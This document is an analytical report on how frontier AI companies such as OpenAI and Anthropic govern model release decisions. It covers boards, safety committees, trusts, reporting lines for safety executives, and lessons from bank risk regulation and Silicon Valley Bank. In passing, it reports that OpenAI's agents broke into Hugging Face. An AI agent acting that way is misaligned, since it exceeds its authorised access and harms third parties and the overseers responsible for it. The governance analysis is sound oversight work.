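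The policy does not say who briefs the trust, how often, or whether the chief executive attends. The trustees have a right to information, but the safety executive has no stated right to speak to them alone.

The power to request a review is most useful if the review arrives before the decision. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It wants to move toward finishing the review before directors and trustees consider the report but has not yet committed to doing so, so for now they may have to judge the report without the reviewers' comments.

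### When both must approve

Version 3.4 requires both the board and the trust to approve a decision to move forward if marginal risk "plays a major role" in it. If the company thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies proceeding *partly* on marginal grounds, it must add a comparison with competitors to the report, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to win regulation. It does not need the board's or the trust's approval for that alone.

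In these cases the trustees come closest to a veto over a model, because they can withhold approval without first replacing any directors, and the board cannot outvote them.

The policy leaves the line between "partly" and "a major role" to judgment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer who approves a report therefore also has a say in whether that approval is sufficient. Directors and trustees see the report afterwards and could object to where the company drew the line, though they would need to notice how much of the argument depended on competitors.

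The approval applies to the Risk Report, which covers models already in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A refusal might therefore come after customers had started using a model, and the policy does not specify whether Anthropic would then have to withdraw it.

The trust's approval right is not permanent either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The board could remove the right over the trustees' objections, although the trustees can dismiss a majority of the directors.

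Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the board to approve safety tests in advance. Anthropic removed this requirement in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often. The change was reasonable, since few directors could have judged the tests, but it means that directors now see results from tests that management chose.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this with a narrower commitment to a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

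In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then match their standard of risk reduction, and delay until it does.

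Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. That could make the world less safe, and the careful company would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but it also gives any developer that is only slightly ahead or behind a reason to continue.

Under the old rule, directors could ask whether the safeguards were adequate. The change makes their job harder because they may also need to know how far competitors have got and how well they protect their models. Directors will get most of that information from Anthropic's managers, who may be guessing.

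Deciding whether a model counts as highly capable is also difficult. Anthropic said in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company has revised the threshold's definition twice since version 3.0. In July it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

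In April the company clarified that it could still stop development whenever it saw fit, and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The directors can therefore still order a delay, but the company's written commitments require one in fewer cases.

Anthropic appears able to afford a delay of a few months, but a long one would leave it paying for computers that earned much less. Mowshowitz notes that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate of about $450 billion in cloud computing commitments over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

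### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Large, diversified companies have less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to build their boards around AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft have assigned AI risks to committees with many other duties, and executives decide on releases. The details below date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since.

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, prepares a response plan when test results suggest that a model may be near a dangerous level of capability, according to the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A corporate body must approve the plan. The framework's examples are the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and safety compliance, which are internal councils of executives and specialists, not committees of Alphabet's board. Shane Legg, one of the laboratory's founders,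 led the AGI Safety Council in 2025.

The Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board oversees the company's major risks. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, an investor, proposed that Alphabet explicitly add responsibility for AI to the committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. A committee can oversee AI under a general mandate, but a specific one makes it harder for directors to claim that AI was someone else's responsibility.

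Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) requires staff to send test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has overseen the company's work on responsible AI, which also includes fairness and privacy.

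Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a leadership team decide whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The board has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the stockholders' votes and can therefore determine who sits on the board. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Although that dispute did not concern frontier models, it suggests that outside stockholders can achieve little when the chief executive controls most of the votes.

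xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) planned to make named individuals, called risk owners, responsible for particular dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Naming someone makes it easier to establish who should have acted, but it does not by itself give that person a way to reach the directors. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and the company's listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times, whereas Anthropic spreads its founders' votes among seven people. A SpaceX director who wanted to stop a model would be opposing a man with far more control over the company than Dario Amodei has over Anthropic.

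### The companies compared

A dash in the table marks an open question and is not evidence that a company has no rule.

| Company and body | Members' independence | Power to stop a release | Information that must reach members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | No OpenAI executives; three of five members also sit on the commercial board | Yes, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds | The company has promised briefings on major releases and regular technical reports; the chair may attend commercial board meetings |
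| Anthropic: board, with a safety and risk committee | The trust controls four of seven board seats; neither committee member is an executive | The full board can direct management and must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; the committee's own power is unclear | Risk Reports with internal feedback, the safety roadmap and quarterly updates on possible breaches |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial interest; existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company | Only by withholding approval of Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, or indirectly by replacing directors | Risk Reports with internal feedback, the safety roadmap and regular briefings |
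| Alphabet: Audit and Compliance Committee | Independent, as listing rules require of audit committees | — (internal councils approve safety plans) | — |
| Meta: Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | Independent, as listing rules require of audit committees | — (a leadership team approves releases) | — |
| Microsoft: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | — | — (executive officers or their delegates approve releases) | — |
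| xAI: SpaceX's board | — | — | — |

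## The case for letting the chief executive decide

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one other officer. Directors at both companies can intervene, but executives run the process and make the decision, which directors then review.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Before OpenAI deploys a model that might reach a dangerous level in one of these areas, staff run automated tests with warning scores chosen in advance. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG considers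 both the scores and how far to trust the tests. It may then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It explains how the harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and it "will strive" to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The SAG therefore does some of the weighing of safety against business before the chief executive sees the case.

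The SAG's recommendation goes to Sam Altman or someone he designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without hearing from the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.

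Under the framework, the SSC can review the decision and require reports from OpenAI's leaders, and the full board can reverse the decision. The agreement with California also lets the SSC halt a release itself. The framework does not require leaders to tell the SSC when they overrule the SAG. But OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. That would make it hard for a chief executive to hide from staff that he had ignored a warning.

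### The promised rewrite

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would revise its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. On 19 November, Stokel-Walker still described the decision process using the April 2025 version. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

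The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also committed to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and described the stronger safeguards the model would need. OpenAI can reasonably argue that this kept its commitment to specify safeguards first. But it was working out the standard for its most dangerous class of model while preparing to release one.

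OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its written policy. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from training to use by employees, and another before customers get it. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. If "may" is meant literally, the SAG's role in these reviews is less certain than under the framework, where it receives the test results for every covered model before deployment. The wording may also just be loose.

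### What two executives sign at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive together give final approval to each Risk Report. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how the company will proceed with developing or deploying the models the report covers. Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk also need approval from the board and the trust.

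The officer is also solely responsible for other duties, including approving relevant development and deployment decisions, checking that the safety work has enough resources, and reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. The contract review matters because a partnership with a delivery date can put pressure on an evaluation months before anyone runs it. An officer who sees the contract early can object while the company is still negotiating.

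On a plain reading, Anthropic's policy calls for the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's, whereas Altman can go ahead without OpenAI's SAG. But the policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for a disagreement between the two and no protection for the officer's job, so a chief executive facing a deadlock could presumably appoint a different officer.

### Who holds the safety posts

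OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The team had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, also left in 2024, and Johannes Heidecke replaced her.

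In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, its main rival, as head of preparedness, a post concerned with the most severe risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Altman announced the appointment himself and said he and Scandinaro would work together on changes across the company. That suggests direct contact between them but doesn't establish a formal reporting line.

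Heidecke's departure followed in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by *Wired*, describes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, merging the safety and research organisations. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would become interim head of safety systems under her. The ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also left by mid-August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

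The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject. It is unclear whether one team still considers the subjects together. A director would want to know, because a model that is slightly worrying in three areas may deserve more caution than any one specialist would recommend.

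| Post | Latest known holder | Reports to | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Unconfirmed; presumably Mark Chen | July 2026 |
| OpenAI: head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese | July and August 2026 |
| OpenAI: research leaders for each risk area | Names not given | Saachi Jain | August 2026 |
| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Unclear | July 2026 |
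| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | Unclear | October 2024 |

Some of these entries may have been out of date by December. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* confirmed in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, but OpenAI's August statement did not mention one. Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The governance section of the current policy does not name the officer or give a reporting line. The companies may have stated the missing reporting lines elsewhere.

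If Glaese reports to Chen and Chen reports to Altman, two research managers stand between OpenAI's head of safety and its chief executive. It would then be too generous to say that "the safety executive reports to the chief executive." The information Altman gets may also have been summarized twice.

### Why one decider might be safer

One argument for letting the chief executive decide is that it makes clear who is responsible. If a model that OpenAI has released helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the board knows who accepted the risk. If the release had needed agreement from an executive, an advisory group and a committee, each could have relied on the others to catch the problem. The ban on filibusters is also easier to defend on these grounds, because it stops advisers from blocking a release by never giving an answer and makes the chief executive responsible for going ahead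 without one. Anthropic's requirement for two signatures makes responsibility slightly less clear, but the board can still easily identify the two people who signed.

A chief executive can also act faster than a board, which matters when a dangerous result turns up weeks before the next board meeting. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent reports, in which the SAG handles the report quickly and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI has also paused some internal training since July and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If executives made those decisions without prompting from the committee, the decisions are good evidence that a chief executive will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. But they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when even an executive who cared only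 about revenue had reason to be careful.

The need for speed supports only part of the arrangement, though. The chief executive should be able to shut down a system or cut off access in an emergency without calling a meeting, but releasing a new model is rarely an emergency.

Executives also know things that briefings often leave out, such as whether a test has given false alarms before and how a new safeguard will affect the rest of the system. A committee that overruled them on the basis of a short summary could make matters worse, for instance by ordering a delay that leaves customers on an older model with weaker protections. This argument is stronger for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a former AI researcher, than for Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before OpenAI, though both need specialists to interpret a bioweapons test.

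The most interesting argument is that a safety executive has more influence inside the research organisation. Chen told *Wired* that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". By the time a finished model reaches a committee, the company has chosen the training data, spent the computing budget and perhaps promised the product to customers. The directors can accept, delay or refuse the model. A safety executive inside the research organisation can ask engineers to filter dangerous biology out of the data before training begins, which is one of the safeguards OpenAI's framework lists. The executive can also argue for protections that need a lot of computing power while colleagues are deciding how to allocate it. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin, and someone who attends the research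 budget meeting is more likely to win that kind of argument than someone who only inspects the finished model.

Colleagues may also be franker with a safety executive they regard as part of the team. If researchers expect every awkward early result to reach the board, they may stop showing such results to the safety staff or stop running the tests that produce them. This worry is plausible, but it is a much stronger reason to handle early results carefully than to keep the safety executive away from directors once the results are final.

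### A decider who also answers for revenue

The chief executive has to answer for revenue as well as safety, which can distort even an honest executive's decisions. Suppose Northmere, the invented company from earlier, could earn an extra $300 million by releasing its model now instead of in six weeks. Suppose also that six weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and that an accident would cost the world $50 billion, of which Northmere would bear $5 billion. The delay is worth $500 million to the world (1% of $50 billion) but only $50 million to Northmere (1% of $5 billion). A chief executive who works faithfully for the company releases the model, even though the world would be better off if he waited. Public benefit corporation law allows directors to count the full $500 million but does little to require it.

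SAG members advise Altman and serve one-year terms, so he or his delegate could leave a troublesome member off next year's list without dismissing anyone, and directors would see nothing unusual to ask about. This weakness in the design doesn't show that OpenAI has exploited it.

Merging safety with research recreates the conflict one level down. Glaese is now responsible for both research and the safety teams that may need to slow it. Her background in alignment may make her a better advocate for caution than an outsider. But she can now settle a dispute between a researcher and a safety evaluator without Altman or the SSC ever learning of it. Chen's memo gives some idea of how often such disputes might arise. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which left it with bigger coordination problems around safety than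 ever. He used this to argue for integration, but the faster pace is also a reason to expect pressure on anyone who asks for more time.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, says the pressure is real. He argued in *The Atlantic* in October that AI companies take far too few precautions, and that OpenAI moves from one release to the next too quickly to do the work properly, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is continually improving its practices. Robinson's view deserves weight because he did the work himself, though he is one departing critic. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general likewise alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens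 AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, so a new reporting line may not solve the problem either. A safety executive with excellent access to the directors can still bring them an assessment that her team had to rush.

Turnover also makes it harder for directors to judge a safety executive's warnings. Directors learn whether to trust someone partly by seeing how earlier warnings turned out. Three people have led OpenAI's safety systems work since 2024, so directors have had little time to do that with any recent head of safety. They have known Altman for much longer, and may trust his account of a particular test more than his knowledge of it justifies.

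### What the power to dismiss assumes

Defenders can reply that directors have the final authority, because they can remove the chief executive. He risks his job if he takes chances with safety, and he risks disgrace if he is found to have hidden a warning. The threat of removal can deter him even if directors never carry it out. Directors also don't need to understand a capability evaluation to recognise that someone misled them.

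This reply depends on directors finding out about reckless decisions. After a disaster, investigators would probably uncover an ignored warning, but a reckless decision that turns out well may leave no trace outside the company. If each release carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, there would be about an 82% chance of ten releases without one. A board that saw only the outcomes could easily conclude that its chief executive had good judgment.

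OpenAI's framework lets the SSC demand information "from OpenAI Leadership", but those are the people whose decision the committee is checking. The Foundation has a wider right of access to employees, but directors are unlikely to see a reason to use it after a smooth presentation.

Dismissal is also too blunt for most disagreements. Directors who think a model needs four more weeks of testing will not normally dismiss a chief executive over it, and he knows that. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, he returned within days. In an ordinary dispute, directors would do better to overrule the chief executive, but first they have to learn that somebody competent disagreed with him. OpenAI's framework does not require anyone to send staff objections to the SSC, whereas Anthropic's directors receive internal feedback with each Risk Report.

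## The case for a safety executive who also answers to the committee

A standing reporting line to the committee would let the safety executive tell directors directly when she disagrees with the chief executive. He would still run the company and, in most cases, decide on releases. But he could no longer decide alone whether she kept her job or what she told the board.

### The parts of a standing line

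The committee would approve the safety executive's appointment, removal and pay. The chief executive could still propose a candidate, since he has to work with whoever gets the job, and he could ask the committee to remove her. But he would have to give the directors his reasons, and she could answer them. The committee should also have to approve negotiated exits, because a company can often get rid of an awkward executive by paying her to leave quietly.

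Letting the committee set the safety executive's bonus would not fully insulate her pay, because she may also hold company shares. Suppose the executive at Northmere, the invented company, holds $20 million of its shares, and news of a six-week delay would cut the share price by 3%. An objection that caused the delay would cost her $600,000. The committee might therefore pay more of her compensation in cash, or in shares that she could not sell for many years.

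The committee would meet privately with the safety executive on a fixed schedule. If she has to ask for a session, the chief executive will realize that she may want to complain about him, so she may put off asking. If the directors see her alone at the end of every regular meeting, the session won't suggest that she has a complaint. At a company that releases several models a year, a launch could easily fall between quarterly sessions, so the committee would also want one before each major release.

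The safety executive would send the same assessment to the chief executive and the committee at the same time. The chief executive could attach a reply but could not change her text. This would stop managers above her from turning an objection into a caveat, although she and her staff would still choose what to include.

Certain events would require the safety executive to report directly to the committee within, say, 24 hours. A company might list a model crossing a danger threshold, a serious incident, a test that ended early, or a decision by the chief executive to overrule her. The list protects her because she doesn't have to judge whether a problem is bad enough to justify going over her boss's head. Directors can also check later whether she complied, since failing to report a listed event is a breach even if no harm followed. The weakness is that someone has to decide whether a listed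 event has happened, and a manager at Northmere could avoid a report by calling a shortened test a "revised test plan".

These protections work best together. Suppose Northmere's chief executive fails to tell directors about 20% of serious internal disagreements, and the safety executive fails to tell them about 10%. If these failures are unrelated, the directors miss 2% of the disagreements. If she stays silent only when he does, because she is afraid to contradict him, they miss 10%. A right to attend meetings gives directors a second source of information, but job protection does more to make that source independent of the chief executive.

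### Three lines of defence

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk and who must manage it, from the leaders of individual research projects up to the chief technology or science officer. The second line, which includes risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges the first. Its head, the chief risk officer, reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

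Schuett argues that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, but he means the internal auditor. His argument only partly supports giving the safety executive a standing reporting line to the committee, because she belongs to the second line. She is still a manager, and she may have approved the safeguards that the directors are asking about. Her advantage is that she sees test results before a launch, whereas in other industries, as Schuett acknowledges, people often think internal audit intervenes too late.

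AI safety teams fit the model awkwardly. Schuett advises companies not to give second-line duties to their existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their responsibility. A team that designs a safeguard and then reports on how well it works is doing both first-line and second-line work. Directors who hear from the head of such a team should ask whether anyone outside it has checked the safeguard.

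The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed the model, though the survey excluded those unfamiliar with it. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk or keeps directors better informed. The nearest evidence is a study of internal audit alone, which surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited units within each company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample was small, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen.

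Schuett also reviews several criticisms that apply to a safety executive. Second-line staff may work so closely with the people seeking profit that they adopt the same attitude to risk. They may lack the skill to challenge the first line, or fail to realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. A standing reporting line to the committee solves none of these problems, and directors would receive a mistaken assessment more reliably.

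### Is Anthropic's board a third line?

In 2024 Anthropic described its board, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, as the third line. It said the board offered an independent view from people who had not developed or carried out the company's plans. Critics on an online forum called this misleading, because the board then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. One of the executives, Dario Amodei, had certainly helped develop the plans.

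One reply was that the trust would soon be able to choose three of five directors, so the board could fairly be called independent. The critics answered that the trust had been slow to use its powers and might choose insiders anyway. The reply has turned out to be partly right, because none of the trust's appointees on the board in October 2026 was an Anthropic executive, although Dario and Daniela Amodei were still directors.

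Removing the two executives would not fully solve the problem. In the model Schuett describes, the third line of defence reports to the board, so the board is not itself a line of defence. A company that calls its board the third line may overlook that directors need somebody to do the checking for them. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no executives on it, which makes it a better audience for an internal auditor than the full board, but two part-time directors cannot do an auditor's work themselves.

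In 2022, when Schuett was writing, AI laboratories of OpenAI's size usually had no internal audit team. He suggested that they create one or give at least one person the job. This would be a fairly cheap addition to a permanent reporting line between the safety executive and the committee. If the executive told directors that a model had passed its cyber tests, the auditor could check whether the executive's team had run all the tests it had planned.

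### What American and European rules require

The clearest legal precedent for dual reporting is Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve's rule for large banks. The version for the largest banks is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), and the same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) for banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Regulators were already considering this arrangement in 2012, when Bank Director described a proposed version for banks with $50 billion or more.

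Regulation YY also requires the officer to tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, in addition to making her regular reports. A chief executive who told her to keep a serious weakness from the directors would be telling her to break the rule. But she is also responsible for resolving such weaknesses promptly, which gives her a reason to delay reporting one until she can also report progress in fixing it.

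The rule's section on risk committees does not specify who hires or removes the officer, require private sessions, or prohibit the chief executive from editing the officer's reports. But under the part on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time), a review team independent of the managers who raise the bank's funding must examine liquidity risk at least once a year and report material problems in writing to the board or the risk committee. An AI company could copy this by having evaluators outside the product organisation send written reports straight to the directors.

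The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs, which closely resemble the three lines with a board above them:

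- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk.
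- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the overseeing body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The Code presumes that a developer which follows these details has allocated responsibility properly, but a developer can instead allocate it in another way that suits its structure. In July, OpenAI put one executive in charge of both research and safety. If it wanted to rely on the presumption, it would have to give the monitoring job to somebody else, because the details separate monitoring from core business.

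The Code does not give the monitoring executive a reporting line to the committee, which gets its independent information from the assurance provider instead. This fits Schuett's view of internal audit as the directors' ally, but it means the executive who knows most about a model's dangers may never meet the directors.

| Part of a standing line | Regulation YY (chief risk officer) | EU Code (monitoring executive) |
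|---|---|---|
| Committee approves appointment and removal | Not required | Not required |
| Protection of pay | Pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk; the rule names no approver | Incentives that encourage unbiased assessment are one sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Private sessions | Not required | Not required |
| Direct reports | To the committee, at least quarterly | Not required; assurance comes from a separate person |
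| Urgent escalation | Must report emerging risks and weaknesses, with no fixed deadline | No deadline for telling directors in the provisions on responsibility or incidents |

The last row shows that the EU's AI Office could learn of a serious cybersecurity breach before the committee does, unless the company has set its own deadline for telling the committee. Under the Code, a developer must normally send the office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach.

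The Code requires a company's top management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage severe risks. The proposal for a standing line can easily miss this protection, which matters because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the safety executive could still halve her team or give her too little computing power to run a test properly. The committee should therefore see her budget and hear from her whether it is enough.

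### What the bank studies found

Two studies of American banks bear more directly on reporting lines than the research on internal audit does. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid compared banks' performance in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher stock returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere, though in the crisis a higher return often meant a smaller loss. They controlled for board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding, and these more familiar features of governance did little to explain which banks did well.

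This is the best available evidence for involving the board, but it isn't quite evidence for dual reporting. The researchers compared officers who reported to the board with officers who reported to the chief executive. An officer who answers to both might get the benefits of board access, or might in practice defer to the chief executive, whom she sees every day.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored each American bank holding company in their sample on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score drew on features such as the chief risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores went on to have a lower risk of extreme losses. Banks that had scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during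 it. Because the score combines several features, the result does not show how much each one contributes. It does suggest that a risk officer's status matters, and a company could neglect that status even if it gave the officer a sound reporting line.

Perhaps the boards that choose such arrangements were already cautious, and their caution led them both to give the risk officer direct access and to avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk functions before the losses, so their result doesn't just reflect banks tightening controls after a disaster. But an underlying difference in caution could still explain both the risk functions and the losses. Researchers can't assign reporting lines to banks at random, and since Regulation YY made dual reporting compulsory for large American banks, they can no longer compare those that have it with those that don't.

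Forcing a reluctant AI company to have its safety executive report to the committee should help if the reporting line itself prevents losses. But if the line mainly reflects a board that already wants to hear bad news, the requirement may produce meetings where the safety executive says little and nobody asks questions.

The findings are also hard to apply to AI companies because banks differ from them. Banks have decades of records on how often borrowers default, and their risk officers can often compare a measured risk with a fixed limit. An AI evaluator may have to judge a capability that no model had a year earlier. A bank's risk officer also knows that government examiners may read her work, which gives her more influence in an argument. Schuett adds that AI companies focus more on research and create a wider range of risks. The studies also measure what happened to banks and their shareholders,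 whereas many victims of an AI accident might have no connection to the company.

But banks and AI companies both make money by taking risks that could hurt outsiders, and their directors rely on staff to measure those risks. A standing reporting line is meant to solve this problem. The evidence from banks justifies moderate confidence that direct access would help at an AI company too, but not an estimate of how much.

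### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, the chief risk officer reported directly to the board's risk committee, according to Fortune (2023). For much of 2022, though, nobody held the post full-time.

In early 2022, SVB began talks with its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about her leaving, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). She stepped down on 29 April under a separation agreement and took an advisory role, which included helping to find her replacement, before leaving the bank in October. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December, while Fortune put the appointment in January 2023. Either way, the post was vacant for at least seven months.

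SVB collapsed in March 2023. It had invested a large inflow of deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. After it announced a large loss, customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion in a day. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The Federal Reserve had supervised SVB, so it was also reviewing its own work, but it was blunt about its supervisors' mistakes too.

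During the vacancy, in July 2022, SVB became subject to the stricter standards for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. It then repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. Managers switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid some of the problem. The Federal Reserve found that the information managers sent the board did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November. A risk officer who regularly met the directors in private might have told them about the problems that summer.

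Still, the vacancy cannot explain everything, because SVB had been breaching its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In May 2022, weeks after Izurieta stepped down, supervisors told the bank that its risk-management programme was not effective. They must have been describing mostly the programme as it was while she held the job. Either directors had not learned of these problems through her reporting line to the committee, or they had learned of them and not acted.

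In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped down, SVB dealt with a breach of its interest-rate limit by changing the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. The timing doesn't show that she opposed the change or lost her job because of it. AI companies face the same danger, because managers can often bring a result within the limit by changing how it is measured. At Northmere, managers might decide that an alarming cyber test was unrealistic and replace it with an easier one. A change to a test after a bad result would be a sensible addition to the list of events that the safety executive must report.

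Banking Dive reported that Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, and suggested that this reflected growing concern. Yet the Federal Reserve concluded that the board put short-run profit above effective risk management. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and took no account of risk. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that the board had failed to hold managers to account and that the bank's lines of defence were ineffective.

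An AI company whose safety executive has a standing reporting line to the committee also needs rules for when that post is vacant. OpenAI, for example, has changed its safety leadership repeatedly. The committee could meet the departing executive alone before she leaves, and name an acting replacement with the same access and protections on the day she does.

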